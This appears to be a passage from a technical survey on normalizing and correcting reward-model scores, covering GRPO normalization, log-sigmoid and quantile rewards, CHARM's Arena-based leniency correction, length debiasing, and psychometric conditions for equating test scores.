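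Experiments give mixed results on whether to divide by each group's standard deviation. *Part I* (2025), a study of common techniques for training reasoning models, found that removing the division helped when rewards were highly concentrated, as on easy data, and made little difference when they varied more. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing it raised the average score for faithfully expressed uncertainty by 0.06. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argues that the division works like an adaptive step size. In Ge's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by the group's standard deviation beat both not dividing and dividing by one global standard deviation, but at 7 billion parameters the three were statistically indistinguishable.

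*GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. The model produced the correct format 76% of the time when rewards were divided by the group's standard deviation and never when they weren't, while accuracy barely changed. Some developers still use this division, including Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026). In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, they sample 16 answers per prompt, subtract from each reward the mean of the other 15, divide by the group's standard deviation, and resample any group whose rewards are all equal.

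The dispute hardly matters for comparing generators. If each generator has its own groups, subtracting the group mean already sets every generator's average to zero.

### Rescaling to a shared range

Another family of methods maps scores onto a fixed interval. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026), which trains models to play visual games, does this separately for each decision. If $q^-$ and $q^+$ are the lowest and highest estimated values among the available moves, a move worth $q$ gets

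$$\frac{q-q^-}{q^+-q^-},$$

and every move gets 0 if all the values are equal. The best move then scores 1 even when all the moves are bad, and a single extreme value compresses the rest. That does no harm when a model only has to choose among the moves in front of it. Comparing the numbers between decisions would assume that the best available move is equally good in each.

Evaluators can also rescale each scorer's whole output range. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with six video reward models whose native ranges differed. It mapped all the scores to the human rating scale of 1 to 5, purely for display, and plotted them beside human ratings of the same test set. The distributions still differed so much that a remapped score of 3 would be high for one model and low for another. VideoReward and VideoScore-v1.1 put most of their scores near the bottom, VisionReward and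 VideoScore-v2 put many near the top, and UnifiedReward's scores formed several narrow peaks. Only Q-Scorer had a broad, continuous distribution, but its average differed from the human average.

Scorers can still differ in their average level when they use the same scale. Tang and colleagues asked general-purpose models to rate videos directly from 1 to 5. Without written criteria, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 1.10 points above the human raters on 240 videos, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.40 points below them on a larger set. Adding criteria improved Gemini's correlation with the human ratings but widened its shortfall to 0.58 points.

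### The log-sigmoid of a centred reward

A more principled transformation starts from what a reward score means under the Bradley-Terry model. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a reference answer for each prompt and count an answer as good if people would prefer it to the reference. If $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference answer's score, the probability that an answer is good is $\sigma(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x))$. Training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of its reward, divided by the penalty's strength. To make that factor depend on the probability of being good, the reward has to be its logarithm:

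$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

An answer that scores the same as the reference gets −0.69, one that scores three points higher gets −0.05, and one that scores three points lower gets −3.05. The transformed reward rises almost as fast as the raw score below the reference and flattens above it. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With the penalty's strength set to 1, training on raw scores would multiply the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, whereas training on transformed rewards would multiply it by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart.

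Subtracting the reference score removes any prompt shift exactly, because the shift is in both scores. The result is relative to the reference, so equal values on two prompts mean equal quality only if the two reference answers are equally good. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on a refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting policy and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. This sets a higher standard on prompts that the policy handles well.

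An ablation tested centring and the log-sigmoid separately. Centring alone didn't change the results of training, as expected, because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the best policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring gave worse results than training on raw rewards. The log-sigmoid flattens above zero, a score that may mean a poor answer on one prompt and an excellent one on another. With both steps, the trained model beat the baseline at every distance from the starting policy, under two automatic evaluators. It also formatted answers as lists and advised users to see a professional less often, both habits that the reward models overrated.

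### Quantiles among reference answers

Ranking goes further than centring, because it discards distances between scores altogether. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, sample $K$ answers $z_1,\dots,z_K$ from a reference policy for each prompt and replace a raw score with the share of those answers it beats, counting a tie as half:

$$C(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbf 1[r(x,y)>r(x,z_i)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[r(x,y)=r(x,z_i)]\Big).$$

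The quantile $C$ depends only on the order of the raw scores on a prompt, so using it removes prompt shifts, changes of unit, and uneven stretching of the scale. If the scores have no ties, the reference policy's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. Balashankar and colleagues use $K=100$, and by their error bound, all the estimated quantiles for a prompt are then within 0.14 of their true values with 95% probability. Equipercentile equating, in educational measurement, also matches scores by their quantiles.

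To show why raw scores need normalizing, Balashankar and colleagues used a reward model trained on a public helpfulness dataset to score 100 reference-policy answers to each of 10 random test prompts, then plotted the scores against their ranks. Evenly spread scores would have formed a straight line, but on most prompts the scores clearly departed from it, by an amount that varied with the prompt. Gaining one point may therefore move an answer past many reference answers on one prompt and only a few on another.

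Balashankar and colleagues call this miscalibration and call $C$ a calibrated reward, but neither label is based on human judgments. The plot is good evidence that the spacing of scores differs between prompts. It doesn't show whether that spacing is wrong, since scores can bunch together when the answers are about equally good.

Balashankar and colleagues tested the transform by training a PaLM 2 policy on three tasks and measuring how often its answers beat the reference policy's at a given distance between the two policies. Quantile rewards beat the competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness and matched them on summarization. A second transformation can then adapt the quantiles to how developers plan to use the model. For example, if they plan to draw four answers and keep the best, an exponential curve gives extra weight to the top quantiles. With this curve, the win rate was up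 to 3% higher than the best competitor's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarization. The judge in these tests was a larger reward model that matched human preferences on 76% to 78% of pairs, so some of the gain may reflect biases common to both reward models.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, apply a softer version to image generators. For each of $N$ images generated from one prompt, they average the predicted probability of beating each of the others:

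$$R_{\text{ca}}(x_i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(r(x_i)-r(x_j)\big).$$

A constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels here too, but the scores' unit still matters, because doubling them all pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. In tests with the image generator SDXL and each of three reward models, training on these win rates produced images that beat the original model's 61.1%, 53.2% and 83.1% of the time, compared with 58.5%, 50.6% and 81.8% for direct preference optimization. Each test used the same reward model for training and for picking the winners, so these modest gains don't show that people would prefer the images.

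A quantile ranks an answer against one policy's answers to the same problem, and that policy is better at some problems than others. Suppose a reference policy solves an easy mathematics problem 95% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and the reward model always scores correct solutions above incorrect ones. An answer at the 90th percentile is then correct on the easy problem and wrong on the hard one. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct answer to the easy problem gets a quantile of 0.525, because it ties with most of the policy's answers, while a wrong answer to the hard problem gets 0.49. Filtering by quantile would barely distinguish these two answers.

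Quantiles also cannot exceed 1, so if two strong generators both beat every reference answer to a prompt, both get 1, however much their rewards differ. A weak reference policy is therefore poorly suited to comparing strong generators, and the quantiles depend on which reference policy is used.

### What happens to A and B

In the running example, A averages 3.0 and B averages 2.0, with 0.4 of the gap due to quality and 0.6 to leniency. To work out the effect of each normalization, we also assume that each generator's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the distribution is the same on every prompt. The last column gives the result for a scorer without the leniency, which would give A an average of 2.4.

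| Normalization | Gap between A and B | Gap without the leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract one common average | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Standardize all scores together | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Standardize within each generator | 0 | 0 |
| Map the range −5 to 5 onto 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Quantile among B's answers | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Standardizing within each generator removes both the leniency and the difference in quality. The other methods keep both but express them in new units. A's average quantile among B's answers is 0.76, for instance, but would be 0.61 without the leniency. With the log-sigmoid, the gap also depends on the reference answer's score. For an answer with A's average score and one with B's, the gap is 0.62 if the reference answer scores 3.0 and 0.19 if it scores 1.0. Some reference score in between would give a gap of 0.4, but only by coincidence.

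A better formula wouldn't help. Write the score of one of A's answers as $s=q+b$, where $q$ is its quality and $b$ is the leniency towards A. Now raise the quality of all A's answers by any amount $\delta$ and lower the leniency by the same amount:

$$s=(q+\delta)+(b-\delta).$$

The scores, and therefore their averages, spreads, ranks and histograms, are the same whether A is better than B by 0.4, better by 1.0, or worse. A normalization depends only on the scores, so it gives the same result in all three cases. Collecting more answers only measures the same distributions more precisely.

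Normalized scores give the right gap between generators A and B only under an assumption about the generators or the scorer. Standardizing within each generator is right if A and B are equally good on average, and common centring is right if the scorer has the same bias for both. Neither assumption can be tested from the scores alone, and the first presupposes the result of the comparison.

### Where normalization is the right tool

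These problems don't apply to normalization in training, where the update depends only on the differences among one policy's answers to a prompt. Centring makes the updates less noisy with no downside. Balashankar and colleagues found that their quantile rewards, computed in advance, gave about the same win rates as GRPO, which normalizes during training.

The other good use of normalization is combining several rewards within one prompt. If a helpfulness score varies by ten points and a safety score by one, their sum mostly reflects helpfulness. Whether normalization comes before or after adding the rewards also matters. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. If one answer earns one point and the other none, GRPO normalizes the sums to advantages of +1 and −1. It gives the same advantages if the first answer earns both points. *GDPO* normalizes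 each reward separately before adding them, which gives +1 and −1 in the first case but +2 and −2 in the second. In the tool-calling experiment, this raised correct formatting from 76% to 81% and average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%, compared with normalizing the sum.

With the log-sigmoid transformation of Wang and colleagues, the sum of the transformed rewards is the log-probability that an answer is good on every property, because adding logarithms multiplies probabilities. This holds if the judgments are independent given the prompt and the answer. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties, and another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but their probabilities of being good on both properties are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum is higher for the balanced answer.

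Lee and colleagues combine rewards by looking for images that score at least as high as another image on every reward model. This step uses only each model's ranking of the images, which doesn't change when scores are converted to win rates. The common range matters in the next step, where they average the win rates across reward models to set a training target.

Normalizing scores for different properties involves choosing how much each property counts relative to the others. If all the answers in a group are almost equally safe, dividing the safety scores by their spread makes a trivial difference in safety count as much as a large difference in correctness. With the log-sigmoid, developers make this choice when they pick the reference for each property. A lower reference makes that property's reward flatten out sooner, and training then concentrates on the others.

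## Adding a fixed correction for each generator or text feature

Reward scores alone can't show whether a generator scores high because its answers are better or because the reward model is lenient toward it, so correcting for leniency requires outside information. CHARM, a method by Zhu and colleagues, gets this information from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from anonymous models. It uses the votes to estimate how much a reward model over-scores one generator, subtracts the excess, and retrains the reward model on the corrected preferences.

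### Generators that score above their human ratings

Zhu and colleagues used five reward models to score answers from 24 generators to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. Average scores generally rose with Arena ratings, but a few generators scored far above the trend. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model whose developers had optimized it on preference pairs. It ranked ninth of the 24 on Arena, yet some reward models scored it above much higher-rated systems. It also came first on AlpacaEval's leaderboard, where a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model with a baseline. Its win rate was 72.4%, compared with 57.5% for the next best of the 24.

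The problem affects more than one model. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 generators that had answers on AlpacaEval, the top 60 included many preference-optimized models of around 7 billion parameters. They suspect the cause is a training method or dataset that these models share.

Some language-model judges have the same bias. Skywork-Critic, a judge trained on preference pairs, chose Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO over the much stronger DeepSeek-V3 on 662 of 1,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a judge that reasons at length before answering, chose Gemma on only 213.

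### Turning a rating gap into a constant

Arena ratings use the Elo scale from chess. If the over-scored generator has rating $E_O$ and a reference generator has rating $E_R$, the expected share of votes for the over-scored one is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_R-E_O)/400}}.$$

This is the logistic formula in a different unit, with about 174 rating points to one point of reward. The reward model's own win rate is the average of $\sigma(s_i^O-s_i^R)$ over prompts, where $s_i^O$ and $s_i^R$ are the two generators' scores on prompt $i$. CHARM finds the constant $\Delta$ that brings this average as close as possible to $P$:

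$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(s_i^O+\Delta-s_i^R\big)\approx P.$$

Suppose A's rating is 69 points above B's, so that voters should prefer A 60% of the time. The raw reward gap of 1.0 implies 73%. Setting $\Delta=-0.6$ lowers A's average from 3.0 to 2.4, which is its score without the leniency, and reduces the gap to 0.4, which implies 60%.

The correction is exact here because the gap is the same on every prompt and the reward has the same unit as the votes. If the two generators' scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the reward model's average win rate drops to 68%, and $\Delta$ is only about −0.45. The unit matters too. If the reward model had no leniency towards A but doubled every real difference in quality, so that A led B by 0.8, the fit would still give $\Delta=-0.4$, which would put A behind any third generator of equal quality.

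To measure how badly a reward model needs correcting, Zhu and colleagues define the mismatch degree as

$$\text{MD}=\left|\frac{\hat P-P}{\max(P,\,1-P)}\right|,$$

where $\hat P$ is the reward model's win rate before correction. The denominator is the largest error possible for a given $P$, so the measure runs from 0 to 1. For A and B it is 0.22.

The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 had a mismatch of 0.639 when comparing Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO with GPT-4o-mini, the reference generator in the main experiments. The ratings implied that Gemma should win about 42% of the time, so the reward model's scores must have implied about 79%. A wrong unit can't explain this, because rescaling doesn't turn an expected loss into an expected win. The mismatch was also between 0.51 and 0.68 against five other reference generators, so the excess seems to come from Gemma's answers rather than from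 the pairing with GPT-4o-mini.

With $\Delta$ fixed, both generators answer 20,000 prompts, and CHARM labels the answer with the higher corrected score as preferred. The reward model trains on these pairs for one pass. The trained model contains no explicit offset for Gemma, so the correction has to work through features that Gemma's answers share.

The labelling step is less precise than the fit because it always picks the answer with the higher corrected score. If A leads B by 0.4 on every prompt after the correction, A's answer gets every label, although voters would choose it only 60% of the time. If the lead instead varied across prompts with the spread of scores assumed above, A would get 65% of the labels. Drawing each label at random with the predicted probability would avoid this exaggeration.

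### What the correction achieved

Zhu and colleagues tested the retrained reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with subtly flawed ones in styles from plain to elaborate. As a control, they retrained each model on the same answers with uncorrected labels. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Original | Retrained, uncorrected labels | Retrained, corrected labels |
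|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

Skywork gained the most. Its accuracy on chat prompts rose 5.2 points, from 68.7 to 73.9. BTRM, which had the least mismatch, gained nothing. The Mistral model's average gain was no larger than the gain from extra training on uncorrected labels.

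Zhu and colleagues then corrected Skywork using eleven different pairs of generators and found a correlation of 0.747 between a pair's mismatch and the improvement on RM-Bench. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the six pairs that include Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, which all have a mismatch above 0.5, and the five that don't, which are all below 0.23. Within the six Gemma pairs, the correlation is only about 0.09. A high mismatch is therefore a fairly good sign that a correction will help, but it doesn't reliably predict the size of the improvement.

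The corrected Skywork model's mismatch on the original pair fell from 0.639 to 0.03, which mostly confirms that the training worked. Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large provide a better test because neither generator was used in the correction. Their win rates against other models also moved closer to the rates that Arena ratings imply. This would make sense if the retrained model learned about text features that many generators share.

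The improvement carried over to training. Zhu and colleagues used the original and corrected Skywork models to label two sets of preference pairs, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each. They tested the results on IFEval, which is marked by a program, so a pleasing style doesn't raise the score. Under lenient marking, the share of individual instructions followed was 72.1% before training, 72.3% after training on the original labels, and 74.5% after training on the corrected ones. Under strict marking, the model trained on the corrected labels scored only 0.6 points higher than the one trained on the original labels.

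Training directly on the votes was no better than using a constant derived from them. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Skywork on 55,000 real Arena battles, its RM-Bench average fell to 60.4 and its mismatch was still 0.459. They attribute this to such datasets having too few battles with the over-scored generator. Elo ratings also draw on indirect comparisons through other models, so they can be stable even when two generators have rarely been compared directly.

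### What the constant absorbs

CHARM assumes that the Arena win rate reflects two generators' true relative quality on a different set of prompts. Zhu and colleagues justify this partly by the 98% rank correlation between AlpacaEval results and Arena ratings. But a high correlation across many systems can still leave large errors for a few of them. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, for example, is ninth on one list and first on the other. If Gemma really does better on the AlpacaEval prompts than on Arena users' questions, CHARM subtracts that difference as if it were leniency.

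Arena votes also seem to reward style. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which then ran the site, added differences in length and formatting to the regression that produces the ratings. The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with at most 0.031 for headers, lists or bold text. With style held equal, GPT-4o-mini, which CHARM uses as its reference, dropped from 6th place to 11th. A later analysis, LMArena's *Sentiment Control*, found that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Both analyses are observational, so cheerful or detailed answers may simply have been better. To the extent that voters do reward style for its own sake, CHARM trains the reward model to do the same. Gemma's rating may contain a style bonus too, so it isn't clear whether this makes the correction for Gemma too large or too small.

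Changes in the ratings matter less. Between two versions of the leaderboard, GPT-4o-mini gained 43 points and Gemma gained 62, which narrowed the gap between them from 57 points to 38. Using the newer ratings changed Skywork's RM-Bench average only from 71.5 to 71.4, although its chat score fell from 73.9 to 72.5.

A larger problem is that the over-scoring varies with the kind of prompt. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the prompts into six categories, and found a mismatch of 0.32 in mathematics and reasoning, 0.41 in instruction following, 0.54 in creative writing, 0.74 in code, 0.89 in factual questions and 0.88 in the remaining prompts. If the reward model over-scores Gemma in every category and the gap is constant within each, mathematics would need a correction of about −0.8 and factual questions one of about −3. Any single constant between the two would penalize Gemma too much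 in mathematics and leave much of the over-scoring on factual questions uncorrected.

Fitting a separate constant for each category raised the RM-Bench average to 72.3, compared with 71.4 for one global constant. Zhu and colleagues kept the single constant as their main method for simplicity and efficiency, because sorting prompts into categories adds labelling and processing work. That is reasonable for making a reward model somewhat better, but less suitable for comparing generators within a domain, where an error in the constant directly biases the comparison. Separate constants can also be misleading because the paper lists only one overall rating per generator. If Gemma is stronger on factual questions than its overall rating implies, part of the mismatch on those questions reflects quality rather than scorer bias. Even within a category, using a constant assumes that the scorer's bias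 is the same for a generator's good and bad answers.

The relabelled data give some idea of which features the correction affects. Zhu and colleagues divided how often certain features occurred in preferred answers by how often they occurred in rejected ones. This preference ratio fell from 2.38 to 0.61 for emoji and from about 1.25 to 0.87 for bold text, but it hardly changed for length (1.05 to 1.06).

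The emoji figure may reflect an overcorrection. The ratio can differ from 1 even if emoji don't affect voters. If they had no effect and were all Gemma's, for example, Gemma's expected win rate of 42% would give a ratio of about 0.72. The corrected labels give a lower ratio than that, but the evidence is thin because the dataset contained only about 500 emoji.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that CHARM makes reward models more robust to style. This seems right for Skywork, whose scores varied less between plain and elaborate versions of answers after the correction. But on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the correct answer is plain and the flawed one is elaborate, accuracy fell for three of the five reward models, including GRM, which dropped from 49.6% to 48.3%.

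### Correcting for length

Developers can also correct for a feature of the text itself, regardless of which generator wrote it. They usually correct for length, because it is easy to measure and many reward models score longer answers higher. The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty, often 0.001 points per character. If A's answers are 600 characters longer than B's on average, this penalty removes 0.6 points from the gap. That happens to be the right amount in our example, but it would be wrong for a reward model whose scores use a different unit.

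Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the effect of length from the scores instead. They assume that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on a measured feature $c(x)$:

$$r(x)=r^*(x)+b(c(x)).$$

The method estimates the bias at a given length by fitting a straight line through the scores of the answers closest to that length, with the nearest answers weighted most. It repeats the fit with less weight on outliers, then subtracts the line's prediction from the raw score. This needs no human labels, and processing 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on one processor.

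Across 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, rose by an average of 3.11 points for the best version, which applies the fixed penalty before the regression. But the shorter answer is the correct one in 60% of RewardBench pairs, and in 90% of pairs in its Chat Hard section, so a correction that lowers the scores of long answers will look good there even if it is too large. Huang and colleagues got their best results by multiplying the estimated bias by 1.4, which makes the scores favour short answers.

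AlpacaEval uses a related correction for its judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, predict whether the judge will choose model $m$ over baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ with

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\mathrm{SD}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the two models' general strength, $\ell$ is the length of an answer, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of the prompt. The tanh limits the influence of very large differences in length. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted formula and averaging the predictions estimates the win rate the model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

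This made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Asking one version of GPT-4 to be concise or verbose shifted its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, but only between 41.9% and 51.6% after it. The rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement could be chance.

Length control does not remove the over-scoring that CHARM addresses. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO's 72.4% win rate is already length-controlled. Corrections for measured features do not remove leniency towards unmeasured ones. The main advantage of a constant for the whole generator is that it can correct for those too.

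### When a length correction removes quality

All these regressions attribute to length whatever varies with it, including real differences in quality. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the true difference in quality between two answers does not, on average, depend on their lengths. They note that this assumption fails for prompts that ask for the most concise answer possible. LMSYS gives the opposite case, in which an answer to a reasoning question is longer and better because it explains each step.

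In the running example, suppose that such explanations account for 0.2 of A's 0.4 lead in quality, and that none of the leniency depends on length. A length correction would then remove 0.2 of real quality, cutting the gap from 1.0 to 0.8, and leave all 0.6 of the leniency. It would give the correct gap of 0.4 only if all of the leniency and none of the quality lead depended on length. A regression that also includes human ratings could distinguish these cases.

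An experiment by Dubois and colleagues shows an extreme version of the same error. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the answer was much better than the baseline's and of similar length. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, which is appropriate for mostly useless answers. The length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to brevity. Penalizing large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

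RM-Bench can be used to check directly for overcorrection because it varies correctness and style separately. A scorer with no bias towards elaborate answers should do equally well when the correct answer is the elaborate one (Easy) and when it is the plain one (Hard). Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, applied the regression of Huang and colleagues to two reward models. For GRM, accuracy went from 86.7% on Easy and 45.7% on Hard to a nearly equal 69.5% and 67.0%. For FsfairX, it went from 88.4% and 49.8% to 59.6% and 80.1%, so the correction replaced a bias towards elaborate answers with one towards plain answers. FsfairX's overall accuracy stayed at 71.3% and did not reveal this change.

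Preference training shows a similar trade-off. Shinoda and colleagues trained two language models on labels from each of the two reward models. The regression raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations, but in three of them it lowered both the ordinary win rate and the MT-Bench score. The ordinary win rate tends to be higher for longer responses, so part of its fall is harmless. The lower MT-Bench scores are more worrying, although the differences were small.

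Their own method finds the reward-model neurons whose activity tracks length, bold text and three other features, and fixes each at its median value. This largely avoids the losses on Easy but has little effect on Hard, where GRM gained 1.9 points and FsfairX lost 0.8.

The right size for a length correction also depends on the request. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many prompts have no well-defined correct length, and shows that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

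Choosing which features to correct for each dataset can improve a reward model's accuracy. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares a correction for each of several features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), by editing the model's final layer. For a new dataset, it applies the corrections for the features that most influence the model's scores there, without using preference labels. The best single fixed correction, chosen on the original data, raised accuracy by 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points on three benchmarks. Combining corrections chosen for each benchmark raised it by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points.

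These benchmarks concentrate on cases where superficial features mislead the scorer, so they are poor at detecting the loss of real quality. Policy training is a partial check. One small model gave shorter answers when trained on the edited reward than on the original, and their judged quality was higher (4.53 out of 10, up from 4.29). A second model's answers also became shorter, with no real change in quality (4.02 and 4.01).

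Arena's operators found the same variation between domains. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on search-based answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so they made ratings without style control the default on the search leaderboard while they studied the difference.

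## What educational measurement requires before scores are equated

*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) lists the five strict conditions usually required for scores from two test forms to be interchangeable.

- Same construct: both forms measure the same quality.
- Equal reliability: both forms measure it equally precisely. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between examinees and not from chance.
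- Symmetry: converting a score from one form to the other and back again gives the original score.
- Equity: it makes no difference to an examinee which form he or she takes.
- Population invariance: the conversion is the same whichever group of examinees supplies the data for it.

*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* traces four of these requirements to a 1980 book by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, and calls the other, equal reliability, more of a convenience than a requirement. Kolen and Brennan's textbook includes reliability only indirectly, through a rule that both forms follow the same specifications, as Brennan notes in *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating* (2010). Moses adds that reliability should be high as well as equal, and that examinees should take both forms under the same conditions. In *Linking Scores From Multiple Instruments*, Dorans applies the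 five requirements to health questionnaires by replacing the examinee with a respondent.

Two scores must measure the same dimension before they can be equated, but that dimension can be complex, as Dorans et al. explain in *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* (2014). A reward model may therefore combine accuracy, tone and completeness in one score, but a second reward model would have to combine those qualities in the same way before their scores could be equated.

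### Lord's argument that equating is impossible or unnecessary

Equity is the hardest condition to meet. Wallin and Wiberg (2024), in *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating*, state it formally. If $\varphi$ converts scores on form Y to the scale of form X, then at every level of ability $\theta$ the converted scores must have the same distribution as scores on X:

$$F_{\varphi(Y)\mid\theta}(x)=F_{X\mid\theta}(x)\quad\text{for all }\theta.$$

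Suppose that, without any adjustment of scores, an examinee of ability $\theta$ averages $\theta$ on both forms, but chance errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on X and 1 on Y. If the errors are normally distributed and the pass mark is 1, an examinee of ability 0 has a 2% chance of passing on X and a 16% chance on Y, while an examinee of ability 2 has a 98% chance on X and an 84% chance on Y. The weaker examinee should therefore choose Y and the stronger one X. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) repeats the equating lore that candidates who expect to do badly should gamble on the less reliable form.

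Halving the Y scores would make the errors match, but an examinee of ability 2 would then average 1 on the converted scale and 2 on X. Matching the averages requires a multiplier of 1, so no single multiplier can match both. Lord argued more generally that no conversion can satisfy equity when scores contain error, unless the two forms are indistinguishable, in which case no conversion is needed.

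In *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited*, van der Linden (2019) found an incorrect statistical assumption in Lord's proof. The theorem still holds, because it also follows from test scores being discrete. But van der Linden shows that the opposite result holds for a slightly relaxed version of the problem, in which testers can always equate two forms that measure the same ability, even if their reliability and length differ.

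Van der Linden also advocates local equating, which uses a separate conversion for each level of ability. In the example, a score of 1 on form Y would become 0.5 for an examinee of ability 0 and 1.5 for an examinee of ability 2. This satisfies equity, but two people with the same score on the same form can get different results. Moses reports that critics object to this, and that psychometricians have usually favoured scoring everyone who takes a form by the same rule. Local equating also needs a stand-in for ability, such as an anchor score, because nobody observes ability directly.

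Most practitioners keep a single conversion and accept approximate equity. For this reason, the Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) calls equity a tenet rather than a requirement. In 1982, Morris proposed a weaker version, under which examinees at each ability level should have the same average score on both forms. Testers call this first-order equity. Second-order equity also requires equal variances. Brennan proves that a linear conversion matching the two forms' averages and spreads achieves first-order equity if the forms are equally reliable and their true scores are linearly related.

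Real relationships are nearly always curved, and then high reliability helps too. In Brennan's worked example, lengthening both forms from 20 to 60 questions raised their reliability from about 0.75 to 0.90. The average gap between expected scores fell from 0.37% to 0.14% of the scale. (Testers could also make two reliabilities equal by adding random noise to the better form. Brennan rightly calls this inappropriate, although it would bring the scores closer to equity.)

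Unequal reliability also matters for reward models. Suppose X and Y are two reward models with the errors above, and answer quality has a standard deviation of 1. Matching Y's spread to X's means multiplying Y's scores by 0.79. An answer with a quality of 2 then averages 2 on X but 1.58 on Y's converted scale. Standardizing two reward models' scores this way makes strong answers look weaker on the noisier model, even if neither model is biased.

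### Weaker links, and what they resemble

When two tests don't meet the conditions for equating, testers can still link them for narrower purposes. Authors use different names for the types of linking, but most of the common types have a rough counterpart among reward scores.

| Type of link | What it connects in testing | Nearest comparison of reward scores |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Forms that follow one blueprint | Two closely matched sets of prompts with one scorer |
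| Vertical scaling | Tests of one subject for different school grades | Small and large models that answer easier and harder prompts |
| Concordance | Similar tests with different specifications | Domains that reward overlapping qualities |
| Battery scaling | Tests of different subjects that one population takes | Domains that reward different qualities, with the same generators in each |
| Prediction | One test score and an estimate of another | A reward score and an estimate of a human rating |

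Prediction has the fewest requirements, but it isn't symmetric. If two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8, an answer two standard deviations above average on one has a predicted score 1.6 standard deviations above average on the other. Predicting back from 1.6 gives 1.28, not 2. Holland also notes in *A Framework and History for Score Linking* that predictions work best for examinees who resemble those in the original data. An equation that predicts human ratings from one generator's reward scores may therefore be wrong for another generator.

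Comparing models of different sizes is most like vertical scaling. Third-graders and sixth-graders take tests of different difficulty, and testers link adjacent grades through questions that both grades answer. The measured growth depends on which questions those are. If schools teach division in grades 3 and 4, for instance, a test with a lot of division will show more growth in those grades than in grades 5 and 6. In the same way, a large model might be far ahead of a small one on difficult proofs and barely ahead on simple factual questions, so no single number expresses how much better it is. Moses also warns about the scale's unit. On many vertical scales from the 1980s, the spread of scores shrank in the higher grades, as if weaker pupils were catching up, and nobody definitively established why. An apparent narrowing of the gap between small and large models could come from the scale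 rather than the models.

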